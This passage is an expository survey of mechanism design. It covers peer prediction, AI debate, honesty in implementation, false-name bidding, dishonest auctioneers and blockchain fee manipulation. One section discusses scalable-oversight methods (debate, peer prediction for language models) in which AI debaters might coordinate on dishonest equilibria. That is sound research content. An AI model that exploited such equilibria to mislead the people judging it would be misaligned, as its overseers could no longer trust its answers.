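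The scheme can fail when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose teachers grade essays from 1 to 5, and a teacher who thinks an essay deserves 4 finds it more likely than usual that a colleague would give it 5. Two teachers who both report 4 whenever they think an essay deserves 4 or 5 then agree more often than chance would suggest, and can earn more than honest graders. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online course platform did not satisfy the condition the simple scheme needs.

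Their alternative, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, also rewards certain pairs of different answers. Let

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i,j) - P(i)\,P(j)$$

be the probability that Ann's impression is $i$ and Ben's is $j$ on the same task, minus what it would be if their impressions were unrelated. Write $S(r,r')$ for the score of a pair of reports, and suppose that Ann reports $F(i)$ when her impression is $i$ and Ben reports $G(j)$ when his is $j$. The score on the shared task minus the score on the unrelated tasks then has the expected value

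$$\sum_{i,j} \Delta_{ij}\, S(F(i), G(j)).$$

The mechanism sets $S(i,j)=1$ when $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The expected score for honest raters is therefore the sum of the positive entries of $\Delta$, and no pair of strategies can do better. If either rater ignores her impressions, the expected score is zero, because each row and column of $\Delta$ adds up to zero. The designer has to know which pairs of impressions are positively correlated, but can estimate this from the reports if there are many tasks.

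Other strategies can still earn as much as truth-telling. If Ann and Ben both report the opposite of what they think, they agree as often as honest raters do and also earn 0.3. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves a similar result for a large class of mechanisms whose designer does not know how likely the various signals are. In these mechanisms, at least one equilibrium in which agents swap the labels but are otherwise honest pays at least as much as truth-telling. For two possible signals, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, make truth-telling pay more than any other equilibrium by modifying the original mechanism, which requires the designer to know those probabilities. When raters do only one task each, a designer can sometimes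 still make uninformative play unattractive. In the market that *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes, uninformative equilibria still exist but pay everyone zero.

These guarantees assume that a rater's report can depend only on the impression the designer has in mind. Shnayder and colleagues relay the objection, from a later paper by Gao and co-authors, that raters might coordinate on something else they can both see. Suppose half of the restaurants have names that start with a letter from the first half of the alphabet, and Ann and Ben answer "good" only for those. They always agree about a shared restaurant and agree about unrelated ones half the time, so they earn 0.5, compared with 0.3 for reporting truthfully. Gao and co-authors suggest checking a random sample of reports against the facts instead.

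Raters' impressions are also usually more detailed than the answers the form allows. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies raters who observe a number and answer "good" if it is above some threshold. If everyone uses a high threshold, a rater whose number is just above it will expect most others' numbers to be below it. Under the website's original scheme she should then answer "bad", so using that threshold is not an equilibrium, even though it is an honest way to use the word "good".

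Developers of large language models face the same problem when they train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, since a careless rater is hard to detect. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, propose a payment scheme for such raters called Acyclic Peer Agreement. They hope to prove that it has three properties, including incompatibility with uninformed equilibria, but have not done so in the paper. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to the models themselves, rewarding answers for mutual predictability without using a list of correct answers.

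AI debate is another method for questions whose answers people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, whose verdicts are used as rewards in training. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a version in which a debater earns 1 point for an argument that seems to the judge to refute the previous one, and the refuted debater loses 2. Honesty is an equilibrium because an honest opponent would immediately refute a false argument. But if every argument, true or false, has some reply that convinces the judge, there may be many other equilibria, and Demski later conceded that the judge could not then tell which one the debaters were in. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for a different game, in which a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns them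 probabilities. In every equilibrium where the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds, the prover answers almost all questions correctly, even if both play only approximately optimally. An honest prover can secure a certain payoff, while the estimator can limit any prover to roughly that payoff times the share of its answers that are correct, so a prover that is often wrong would earn more by being honest. The theorem requires that the prover can answer all the subclaims and that the conclusion does not depend on small changes in their probabilities. It also leaves open whether training reaches such an equilibrium.

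### Unwanted equilibria that no mechanism removes

Rafael Repullo proved in 1985 that, in some settings, no mechanism can have the honest equilibrium as its only equilibrium. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) restates his result for ex post equilibrium and illustrates it with an employer who assigns work to two people.

Each of two workers is either a beginner or an expert, and only she knows which. The employer wants to pay experts a high salary and beginners a low one. She also has a delicate task and a perfunctory one to assign, and wants to give the delicate task to an expert if there is just one, and to split both tasks if the workers are equally skilled. The employer asks both workers for their types and gives each a contract that depends on the two reports as follows, with the payoffs from the experiment described below.

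| Her report | The other's report | Her contract | Worth to a beginner | Worth to an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Beginner | Low pay, half of each task | 2 | 1 |
| Expert | Beginner | High pay, delicate task | 2 | 2 |
| Beginner | Expert | Low pay, perfunctory task | 4 | 0 |
| Expert | Expert | High pay, half of each task | 4 | 4 |

An expert always does better by telling the truth. A beginner gets 2 if the other worker reports "beginner" and 4 if the other reports "expert", whatever she reports. Telling the truth is therefore a dominant strategy for her, but so is claiming to be an expert.

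Her claim does matter to the other worker, who gets 4 if she says "expert". If she says "beginner", the other worker gets only 2 when truthful. Two beginners therefore get 2 each if both tell the truth and 4 each if both claim to be experts. If one worker is an expert, the beginner's false claim raises the expert's payoff from 2 to 4 without lowering the beginner's own. Both workers claiming to be experts is an equilibrium in dominant strategies, and every worker does at least as well in it as when both tell the truth. The employer then pays high salaries to beginners.

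Repullo's result implies that the designer cannot remove an unwanted equilibrium of the direct mechanism by asking agents different questions. It runs in the opposite direction to the revelation principle, from the direct mechanism to other mechanisms. Let $f$ be the rule from types to outcomes that the designer wants. Suppose that the direct mechanism for $f$ has an ex post equilibrium in which an agent of type $t_i$ reports $r_i(t_i)$, perhaps falsely. Then any other mechanism that produces $f$ in an ex post equilibrium also has an ex post equilibrium that produces the same outcomes as those reports.

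The proof assumes that each agent's payoff depends on the outcome and her own type. Let $g$ be the outcome rule of the other mechanism and $s_i$ the strategies that produce $f$ in it.

1. Let every agent act as the type she would falsely report. Agent $i$ then sends $s_i(r_i(t_i))$, and the outcome is $f(r(t))$.

2. From agent $i$'s point of view, the others' messages are exactly what honest agents of types $r_{-i}(t_{-i})$ would send. Since $s$ is an ex post equilibrium, no message does better for her against them than her honest one, $s_i(t_i)$, which leads to the outcome $f(t_i, r_{-i}(t_{-i}))$.

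3. Since the false reports were an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, she likes $f(r(t))$ at least as much as that. Putting the two steps together, for every message $m_i$,

$$u_i\big(f(r(t)); t_i\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(f(t_i, r_{-i}(t_{-i})); t_i\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(g(m_i, s_{-i}(r_{-i}(t_{-i}))); t_i\big).$$

So a beginner has no reason to stop pretending to be an expert. However elaborate the employer's questionnaire, beginners can fill it in as experts would. The result concerns ex post equilibrium, so it does not rule out mechanisms that rely on agents having particular beliefs or knowing each other's types. It also assumes that agents care only about outcomes.

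### A small preference for truth

Several economists have dropped that last assumption. Matsushima (2008), in *Role of honesty in full implementation*, assumes that agents dislike lying when it doesn't benefit them and goes against the designer's intention. Even a slight dislike of this kind can eliminate unwanted equilibria. In the contract example, a beginner who cares only about her own contract and dislikes lying even slightly will report truthfully, because the lie gains her nothing.

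Dutta and Sen (2011) show in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals* that one partially honest agent is sometimes enough. A partially honest agent strictly prefers a truthful message to a false one whenever the truthful message leads to an outcome she likes at least as much. She still lies if lying gets her something better. The result requires at least three agents, all of whom know the true state of the world, including each other's preferences. The designer does not know the state but knows that at least one agent is partially honest, and need not know which.

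In the mechanism, each agent announces a state, an outcome and a whole number. If all agents, or all but one, announce the same state and outcome, and the designer's goal permits that outcome in that state, the mechanism selects that outcome. Otherwise, the agent with the highest number chooses the outcome.

If everyone announces the truth, nobody can change the outcome alone, so this is an equilibrium. If everyone announces the same false state, a partially honest agent can switch to the truth without affecting the outcome, because the others still agree. She prefers to do so, which means the unanimous lie is not an equilibrium. If the agents are not unanimous, each of them, with at most one exception, could force the contest of numbers and win it. They refrain only if they already have their favourite outcome. Dutta and Sen assume that the designer's goal permits any outcome that all agents,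 or all but one, like best, so it permits the outcomes of these equilibria too.

The argument is short, but nobody would want to run the mechanism, mainly because it includes a contest to name the highest number. With only two agents, restrictions remain on what the designer can achieve even if both are partially honest. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2013), in *Partially Honest Nash Implementation*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for implementation with three or more agents.

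*Direct Implementation with Minimally Honest Individuals* (Ortner, 2015) replaces the contest with a majority vote on the state. If more than half of the agents announce the same state, the designer chooses the outcome she wants in that state. Otherwise she chooses a fixed alternative. This requires at least five agents, all of whom dislike telling lies that do not affect what they get. Even then, lying can be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose three of five agents prefer the outcome for a false state and announce that state, while the other two tell the truth. Each liar's vote is decisive, so none of them switches. Ortner rules this out by requiring each agent's announcement to be best even if any one other agent behaves unpredictably. The liars fail this test because, if one of the truthful agents joined them, no single liar's vote would matter and each would prefer to tell the truth. Ortner obtains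 the same result by assuming instead that agents play repeatedly, adjust to what the others did and occasionally make mistakes.

People tell white lies fairly readily, which makes both results look fragile. *Implementation, Honesty, and Common Knowledge* (Matsushima, 2020) therefore allows even honest agents to tell them. An honest agent feels guilty only about a lie that increases her material benefit. The mechanism works even if all agents are selfish, as long as this is never common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Agents report how likely they think each state is, and pay small fines that grow with the difference between their reports. A selfish agent therefore wants to match the others. An honest agent would shade her report slightly towards the truth, so anyone who suspects that she may face an honest agent shades hers too,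 as does anyone who suspects that another agent has this suspicion. This process stops only when everyone is truthful.

Adversarial agents, who always behave dishonestly, can keep selfish agents from settling on the honest equilibrium. *Social interaction and epistemology in information elicitation* (Matsushima, 2022) finds that the outcome depends on who expects to meet whom. For example, if one group of selfish agents mostly meets honest agents, and a second group mostly meets the first, both groups can end up truthful, even if the second sometimes meets adversaries.

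Brown and colleagues tested whether a dislike of lying leads people to report honestly under the employer's contracts. They ran 14 sessions at Texas A&M University with 159 subjects. Two thirds played workers, whose types changed from round to round. The others stood in for the employer and made no choices. They earned 5 if the reports revealed both workers' types correctly, 3 if only one and 1 if neither, so a false report lowered their earnings.

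Workers in the experiment either chose between neutral labels such as "Option A" or had to type a sentence such as "I am an expert". Some groups could also leave the question blank. If only one worker did so, the mechanism treated her as the opposite of whatever the other reported. When the other worker leaves the question blank, a beginner gets 2 for claiming to be an expert and 4 for telling the truth, so the false claim is no longer a dominant strategy.

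With neutral labels and two options, both workers chose the "expert" action in 60.8 percent of cases. Both chose the truthful action in 28.3 percent. In almost all of the truthful cases both workers were experts, so those cases count towards both figures. The last two columns below give the estimated percentage-point change from this baseline in how often each equilibrium occurred.

| Version | Beginners truthful | Beginners claiming to be experts | All claim to be experts | All truthful |
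|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels, two options | 20.2% | 79.8% | baseline | baseline |
| Explicit statements, two options | 65.2% | 34.8% | −39 | +36 |
| Neutral labels, blank allowed | 26.5% | 68.1% | −11 (not significant) | +8 (not significant) |
| Explicit statements, blank allowed | 51.1% | 40.3% | −38 | +28 |

Making people state the lie in words had a large effect, though the incentives were identical. Still, about a third of beginners' reports were false. A beginner's false claim gained her nothing directly, so in theory even a tiny dislike of lying should have stopped her. Some subjects may not mind lying, and others may have cared more about helping their fellow worker, in the hope that others would do the same. The employer also needs more than one honest worker, because each worker is the only source of information about her own type. In Dutta and Sen's model, one honest agent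 is enough because every agent knows the whole state, so one of them can undermine a unanimous lie.

### Misreporting when truth is dominant

People can also misreport when truth is the only dominant strategy. In the version with neutral labels and a blank option, beginners chose the truthful action only 26.5 percent of the time. The two main actions gave a beginner different payoffs only if the other worker left the question blank, which happened 2.7 percent of the time, so Brown and colleagues put the expected cost of the false claim at about five cents. At that cost, the false claim may have been a sensible choice for subjects who hoped to coordinate on the better equilibrium.

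In other settings, people seem not to see that telling the truth is their best strategy. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter kind of dominance to explain when this mistake is likely. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where an agent might first depart from it, the best result she could get by departing is no better than the worst she could get by continuing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, for every agent, playing according to her true type is obviously dominant.

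The sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. If Ann values the item at 10, her worst outcome from bidding 10 is a gain of 0, while her best outcome from bidding 11 is a gain of 10, which happens if Ben bids 0. To see that 11 is no better than 10, she has to compare the two bids separately for each bid Ben might make. She doesn't need to do this in an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left. At a price of 6, leaving gives her exactly 0, while planning to stay until 10 can't give her less than 0. Once the price passes 10, staying can only lose her money. Economists usually treat the two auctions as equivalent, but in Li's experiments people played the dominant strategy considerably more often in the ascending one. Similarly, they played it more often when they chose from the remaining items on their turn than when they submitted a ranked list in advance.

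The same distinction applies to the workers' contracts. Truth is obviously dominant for experts in all four versions, since it always gives them at least 2 and any other report gives them at most 2. At least 97 percent of their reports were truthful. Truth is not obviously dominant for beginners, since it can yield as little as 2 and a false claim can yield as much as 4.

Misreporting also occurs where much more is at stake. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied the system that assigns applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel. Applicants submit a ranked list, and ranking programmes truthfully is a dominant strategy. Some programmes appear on the list twice, once with a scholarship and once without. Some applicants ranked a programme without the scholarship above the same programme with it, which is very unlikely to be their true preference. This mistake is harmless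 if the applicant had no chance of the scholarship, so not everyone who misreported lost by it.

One remedy is to change the mechanism, but obviously strategy-proof versions often don't exist. Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas have studied whether a better description of the same mechanism can make its incentives easier to see. They suggest telling each participant that the others' reports determine a menu of outcomes, and that she will get the outcome on that menu that her own report ranks highest. In a second-price auction, the other bids set a price for Ann, and she buys at that price if her bid is higher. This description makes it fairly clear that she should bid what the item is worth to her. But if a beginner were choosing between the employer's two original reports, her menu would always consist of two contracts she values equally, so even a perfectly clear description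 would give her no selfish reason to tell the truth.

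## Manipulations that a model leaves out

Explaining to people that telling the truth is their best strategy helps only if that is correct. A proof that truth-telling is best compares it only with the alternatives the analyst has listed, called the deviation set. If an agent can gain by playing a strategy outside that set, the designer cannot rely on the theorem, even though it is still true.

Some omissions do not matter. Vickrey's proof does not cover extra bids that Ann places under other names, but these never help her when only one item is for sale. They cannot lower the highest bid from anyone else, which is the least she must pay if she wins, and one of them may come second and raise her price. Extra names can help a great deal when two items are for sale.

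### False names

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends the second-price auction to several goods. Bidders state what each combination of goods is worth to them, and the mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each bidder then pays the loss that her presence causes the others:

$$\text{payment of } i = (\text{best total for the others if } i \text{ were absent}) - (\text{total for the others now}).$$

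With one item, the winner pays the second-highest bid. If each bidder uses only one name, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy and the goods go to the bidders who value them most.

Suppose Ann values goods A and B together at 10, Ben values them together at 8, and neither has any use for one good alone. If both are honest, Ann wins and pays 8. Now suppose Ben opens a second account and bids 10 for A from one account and 10 for B from the other. His bids total 20 and beat Ann's.

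The first account pays the best total the other bidders could get without it, minus the total they get with it. The best total without it is 10, whether Ann gets the pair or the second account gets B, and the others also get 10 when the first account is present, because the second account wins B. So the first account pays 10 − 10 = 0, and by the same calculation so does the second. Ben gets both goods for free and gains 8. The seller's revenue falls from 8 to 0, and the goods go to the bidder who values them less.

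*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) calls a mechanism false-name-proof if bidding truthfully under a single name is a dominant strategy even for someone who can use several names. A bidder can profit from false names without exaggerating her values. In the paper's example, one bidder values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival wants only the pair, at 12. Under one name, she wins both goods and pays 12. If she bids 7 for each good under a separate name, each name pays the rival's bid minus the other name's bid, 12 − 7 = 5, so she pays 10 in total.

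They also prove that no other mechanism can fix this while always giving the goods to those who value them most. They prove this by constructing three situations.

1. Ann wants only A, at 10. Cal wants only B, at 10. Ben wants only the pair, at 12. Ann and Cal should win. Ann would still win if she reported anything above 2, so the mechanism cannot charge her more than 2, or she would report less. The same is true of Cal.

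2. Dora values each good at 10 and the pair at 20, and Ben is the only other bidder. She could pose as Ann and Cal and pay at most 4 in total. If the mechanism is false-name-proof, it must therefore charge her at most 4 under her own name.

3. Dora values each good at only 5 and the pair at 10. Now Ben should win, since he values the pair at 12. But Dora can claim to value each good at 10, win both and pay at most 4, so truthful bidding is not dominant.

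Designers who insist on false-name-proofness therefore have to accept some loss of total value, possibly a large one. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, any false-name-proof auction with $m$ goods achieves in the worst case at most $2/(m+1)$ of the best possible total value, which is a fifth for nine goods.

The alternative is to keep VCG and identify when bidders can profit from false names. Ben's trick works because Ann's demand is all-or-nothing. Yokoo and colleagues show that VCG is false-name-proof if the goods are identical and each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* shows by example that, in general, false names can be profitable even when each bidder's own values have diminishing returns. It also proves that a bidder cannot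 gain from false names if the combined valuation of all her rivals has diminishing returns.

Using false names can also backfire. Suppose Cal joins Ann and Ben in the auction and wants only A, which he values at 9. Ben's first account now displaces Cal and pays 9, while his second still pays 0, so Ben pays 9 for goods worth 8 to him. If Ben is unsure who else is bidding, he may prefer to bid honestly.

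Gafni and colleagues study this trade-off with two identical goods and bidders who each want either one good or both. With two bidders, truthful bidding is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium whenever each bidder wants just one good with probability at least 2/3, however the values are distributed. With three or more bidders, no probability below 1 guarantees this for every distribution. In their calculations, the probability needed to deter false names rose rather than fell with the number of bidders.

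Other work on VCG allows false names but assumes that bidders never risk a loss. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) points out that many reassuring welfare results depend on this assumption. It would exclude Ben's bids, which can leave him worse off than not taking part, so those results do not apply to a bidder willing to gamble as he does. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) also lets a bidder withdraw some of her false names after seeing the result. A mechanism needs a stronger property than false-name-proofness to resist this.

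### Dishonest auctioneers

Vickrey's theorem also assumes an honest seller. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) ask which auctions a seller would run honestly even if she had the chance to cheat. They imagine an auctioneer who deals with each bidder separately by telephone. She promises to follow certain rules but can break them only if no single bidder would notice.

A deviation by the auctioneer is safe if everything a bidder observes always has an innocent explanation, meaning that some types of the other bidders would have produced the same messages and result under the rules. If a bidder in a second-price auction bids \$100, wins and has to pay \$99, the innocent explanation is that somebody else bid \$99. An auction is credible if no safe deviation raises the auctioneer's expected payoff.

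This kind of cheating is fairly common. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot. They also cite reports of online advertising exchanges that raised their minimum prices after the bids had come in.

They then look for auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue, assuming that bidders' values are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution and that only the winner pays. Such an auction can have any two of the following properties, but not all three, and each pair determines one familiar format.

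| Auction | One sealed message per bidder | Truth is dominant | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

A credible sealed-bid auction must charge the winner her own bid. If her payment also depended on the other bids, the auctioneer, who sees them all, could charge her the highest price that some set of rival bids would justify. But truthful bidding is a dominant strategy only if the payment depends on the other bids. Replacing a mechanism with a direct one, as the revelation principle recommends, can therefore destroy credibility, because the auctioneer learns everything before she names a price. The proof of that principle assumes that the mediator is honest.

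The ascending auction avoids the problem by giving the auctioneer less information. Suppose two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, the reserve price (the lowest price the seller accepts) is 0.5, and Ben drops out at 0.6. An honest auctioneer sells to Ann for 0.6. A dishonest auctioneer could invent a rival and let the price rise to 0.7. But the auctioneer knows only that Ann's value is above 0.6, so there is a one in four chance that Ann drops out too and the item goes unsold. The expected revenue from the fake bid is 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, which is less than the 0.6 from selling honestly.

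These results depend on what the bidders can see and already know. If bidders can communicate over a public channel, cryptography can restrict the auctioneer further. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports cryptographic auctions of this kind that are optimal, strategy-proof and credible when values follow certain distributions.

Akbarpour and Li assume that every bidder knows the optimal reserve price. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) drop this assumption in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*. In their model, only the seller knows how much the item is worth to her if she keeps it, and her best reserve price depends on that value.

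In their example, each of two bidders values the item at 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.7. In the optimal first-price auction, a seller with cost 0 accepts bids of 1 or 5/3, and one with cost 0.7 accepts only a bid of 2. Bidders with the high value always make the higher bid available. Now suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder has bid 5/3. If she treats the second bidder honestly, she ends up with 5/3. If she tells him that the reserve is 2, she has an even chance of getting 2 and otherwise still has the 5/3, so she expects

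$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac53 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = \tfrac{11}{6}.$$

Neither bidder sees anything odd, because a seller with a higher cost would have quoted the second bidder the same reserve. If the early bids are poor, the seller can instead lower the reserve for the last bidder, who doesn't know that he is last and bids as though he faced more competition. When costs and values vary continuously, Banchio and colleagues show that the seller in an optimal first-price auction has a profitable safe deviation with probability 1. They also prove that no sealed-bid auction is both optimal and credible in this setting. This also hurts the seller, because bidders who expect her to cheat will bid less.

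The ascending auction remains credible even if the seller runs it by telephone. If she knows that the first bidder will pay at least a certain amount, her best plan is to ask the second to beat it and then return to the first, as the rules require. A seller who prefers sealed bids can restore the credibility of the first-price auction by announcing her reserve publicly, so that she cannot quote different reserves to different bidders. This works unless she makes a deal with one bidder before the announcement.

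### Threats outside a transaction fee auction

On a blockchain, users bid for a place in the next block, and the miner who produces the block runs the auction. The miner may be anonymous and can leave out any bid or insert her own. In a second-price auction, she would add a fake bid just below the highest one.

Ethereum therefore adopted a different rule, EIP-1559. The protocol sets a price $p$ for each block. Each user included in the block pays $p$, and the protocol destroys, or "burns", that money. A user may add a tip for the miner and set a limit on her total payment. If more users are willing to pay $p$ than the block can hold, they compete through tips, and the rule becomes a first-price auction with a reserve of $p$. Theorists mostly study the case where the block has room for everyone willing to pay $p$, so nobody needs to tip. The miner then earns no fees, only a fixed reward for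 the block.

In 2020 Tim Roughgarden proposed conditions for judging such rules. User incentive compatibility means that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy if the miner follows the rule. Myopic miner incentive compatibility means that the miner cannot earn more from the current block by leaving out bids or inserting fake ones if users bid honestly. EIP-1559 satisfies both conditions when the block has room for everyone. Each user faces a fixed price $p$ and can only accept or reject it. The miner earns nothing whichever bids she includes, and would have to pay $p$ for each fake bid. Under the same assumption, the rule also resists some forms of collusion between the miner and users.

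Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2024), in *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, found a profitable manipulation that violates neither condition. The miner announces, for instance on a website, that she will exclude anyone who does not pay her a separate fee $\gamma$. Suppose users' values are uniform between 0 and 1 and $p$ is 0.2. Users with values of at least $0.2 + \gamma$ will pay the fee, so the miner expects $\gamma(0.8 - \gamma)$ from each user, which is largest when $\gamma$ is 0.4.

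| Per user, on average | Rule followed | Fee of 0.4 demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inclusion | 80% | 40% |
| Miner's revenue | 0 | 0.16 |
| Money burned | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| User's gain | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The condition on users still holds because it is about what they should bid when the miner is honest. The condition on miners also holds because it compares the rule only with other ways of choosing the block's contents. The deviation set did not include deals like this one, in which a fee is paid outside the auction in return for a choice made inside it.

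The miner neither gains nor loses by excluding a user who refuses to pay, because she would earn nothing from him anyway. Her threat is therefore more credible than the incumbent's threat to fight in the market-entry game, where fighting would have reduced the incumbent's payoff by 2. Ganesh and colleagues assume that she can commit to her announcement. They also consider only one block. A user who can wait may find that the next block's miner asks for less, so the threat is strongest against people in a hurry.

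Their remedy is a further condition, off-chain influence proofness. They let the miner commit to any mechanism she likes outside the protocol. It collects messages and payments from users and determines how she and they act in the official auction, although users may ignore it and bid directly. A strategy profile in which everybody uses only the official auction is off-chain influence proof if

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{miner's revenue}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\text{miner's revenue under } M \text{ when users play } \sigma]$$

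for every outside mechanism $M$ and every Bayes-Nash equilibrium $\sigma$ among the users that it can produce. This is demanding, since the miner gets to choose the equilibrium as well.

To check the condition, one needs the most that any outside mechanism could earn. A theorem by Roger Myerson gives the answer in terms of the user's virtual value,

$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)},$$

where $F(v)$ is the probability that a user's value is at most $v$ and $f$ is the density. Roughly, $\varphi(v)$ is the extra revenue from serving users with value $v$, after allowing for the lower price that everyone with a higher value then pays. In any equilibrium where users with a value of zero pay nothing, the expected payments equal the expected sum of the virtual values of the users served. A miner who has to burn $p$ for each of them therefore does best to include exactly those with $\varphi(v)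 \ge p$. For uniform values $\varphi(v) = 2v - 1$, so with $p = 0.2$ the cutoff is 0.6. This is the cutoff that the fee of 0.4 produces, so no cleverer scheme would earn her more.

*Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, December 2025) starts with rules that charge each included user a price $Q$, burn $B$ of it and give the rest to the miner. Such a rule is off-chain influence proof exactly when $B = \varphi(Q)$. With uniform values, a price of 0.6 requires a burn of 0.2. The miner then receives 0.4 per transaction from the protocol and has nothing to gain from threats. If the protocol burned more, she would demand an entry fee. If it burned nothing, she would offer users a rebate of 0.1 to bring in everyone with a value above 0.5. EIP-1559 burns the whole price, which is more than $\varphi(Q)$ in this example.

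For general rules, Ganesh and colleagues treat the miner as a shopper. Each user is an item on sale, worth that user's virtual value to her, and the burn is what she pays for the items she takes. She has no reason to go outside the protocol if the burn is the price that a truthful auction would charge such a shopper. In symbols, there must be a function $U$ of the virtual values, convex and never decreasing, such that

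$$X = \nabla U(\varphi), \qquad B = \varphi \cdot \nabla U(\varphi) - U(\varphi),$$

where $X$ lists each user's chance of inclusion, $B$ is now the total burn, and $\varphi$ is the list of virtual values. For a fixed burn $b$ per transaction, $U$ is the sum of $\max(\varphi(v_i) - b,\, 0)$. Its gradient is 1 for each user with $\varphi(v_i) > b$ and 0 for the rest, and the formula for $B$ gives $b$ times the number included. The identity is a necessary condition under mild assumptions on the distribution, such as a continuous $\varphi$. The converse in the paper is narrower. It covers rules designed for a known distribution that already charge users the payments needed for truthful bidding.

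Few practical rules pass. If the miner can see the bids, a rule that does not randomise and also keeps honest play optimal for users and miner inside the auction has to be a posted price with the matching burn. Even that fails if the block can fill up, because a posted price may attract more users than the block can hold. Some randomised rules work when values have a known upper limit, but they are complicated. The protocol also has to know the distribution of users' values to set the burn, which is hard when demand changes suddenly for reasons that cannot be inferred from past blocks.

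### Condemning a harmless deviation

A deviation set can also be too inclusive, so that an analyst rejects a mechanism because of a profitable deviation that does no damage to honest play. For example, suppose users encrypt their bids in a second-price auction. The miner sees who has bid but not how much, and the bids become readable only after she has decided which to include and whether to add any of her own. This stops her from placing a fake bid just below the highest one, but the auction still fails myopic miner incentive compatibility because she can profit from adding a fake bid that acts as a reserve price.

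Suppose a block has one place and two users compete for it, with values uniform between 0 and 1. Without a reserve, the miner earns the lower of the two values, which is 1/3 on average. With a reserve of 1/2, there are three cases.

- Both values are below 1/2, with probability 1/4, and she earns nothing.
- Exactly one is above 1/2, with probability 1/2, and she earns 1/2.
- Both are above 1/2, with probability 1/4, and she earns the lower one, which is then 2/3 on average.

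Her expected revenue is 0 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. The deviation pays, so the condition is violated.

Users can still bid their values. The miner chose the reserve of 1/2 before learning anything about the bids, so for each user it works like one more rival bid, and bidding truthfully is optimal against any rival bids. If she could read the bids first, the reserve would depend on them, and users would have to bid below their values.

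Ganesh and colleagues therefore propose that the miner should set a reserve price as part of the protocol. A miner complies if she chooses a reserve that does not depend on the bids, includes every bid and adds no fake bids. Setting the reserve at 1/2 then counts as honest play. They prove that honest play is optimal for users and the miner in this version, and that the mechanism is off-chain influence proof. The second result follows from another theorem of Myerson's, which shows that a second-price auction with the right reserve earns as much as any mechanism can when values are drawn independently from one well-behaved distribution. The miner therefore cannot earn more by running a different mechanism off-chain.

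The new rules change which strategy counts as honest, and one could object that this only defines the problem away. The reason for the change, however, is that users keep their dominant strategy. Some uses of the miner's power would fail that test. The new rules do not let her exclude all bids whenever their number is even, for example, because a user might then benefit from adding a dummy bid of zero.

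The reserve does not harm incentives, but in the example it leaves the place empty a quarter of the time and lowers the users' combined expected gain from 1/3 to 1/6. The auction also remains vulnerable to a miner who colludes with a user. Ganesh and colleagues prove that rules that keep honest play optimal inside the auction cannot provide both strong protection against such collusion and off-chain influence proofness.

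The wider model still omits some sources of profit outside the auction. For example, if a user's transaction is a trade on an exchange, the miner may be able to place her own trades just before and after it and profit from the change in price.

### Profits and bribes from outside

In *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, Ford and Böhme (2019) argue that outside profits undermine the whole practice of assuming rational participants in open systems. They reason from three premises that if a system is safe as long as nobody acts against their own financial interest, someone can make it profitable to break the system by betting against it elsewhere.

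1. The system is open. Anyone can join under a cheap, anonymous identity, so the police or the courts cannot be expected to deter an attacker.

2. The system does not dominate the world economy. Outsiders can raise or borrow sums comparable to everything it is worth.

3. The system really depends on its assumption about behaviour. There is some strategy that participants are supposed to avoid because it loses money, and playing it would visibly break the system, or at least make a failure appreciably more likely.

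An attacker joins the system and behaves well until she can do damage. Meanwhile, she sells the system's currency short on a separate market. She borrows coins and sells them, and profits if the price falls before she buys them back to return them. Then she attacks. The attack looks irrational inside the system because it loses her money there, but her profit from the short sale more than covers the loss.

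Suppose the attack costs \$10 million, she has sold \$100 million of coins short, and a successful attack would cut the price by 30 percent. If the attack is sure to work, she makes \$20 million. In general, if it costs $C$, works with probability $q$ and cuts the price by a fraction $d$, and she has sold coins worth $S$, her expected profit is

$$q\,d\,S - C.$$

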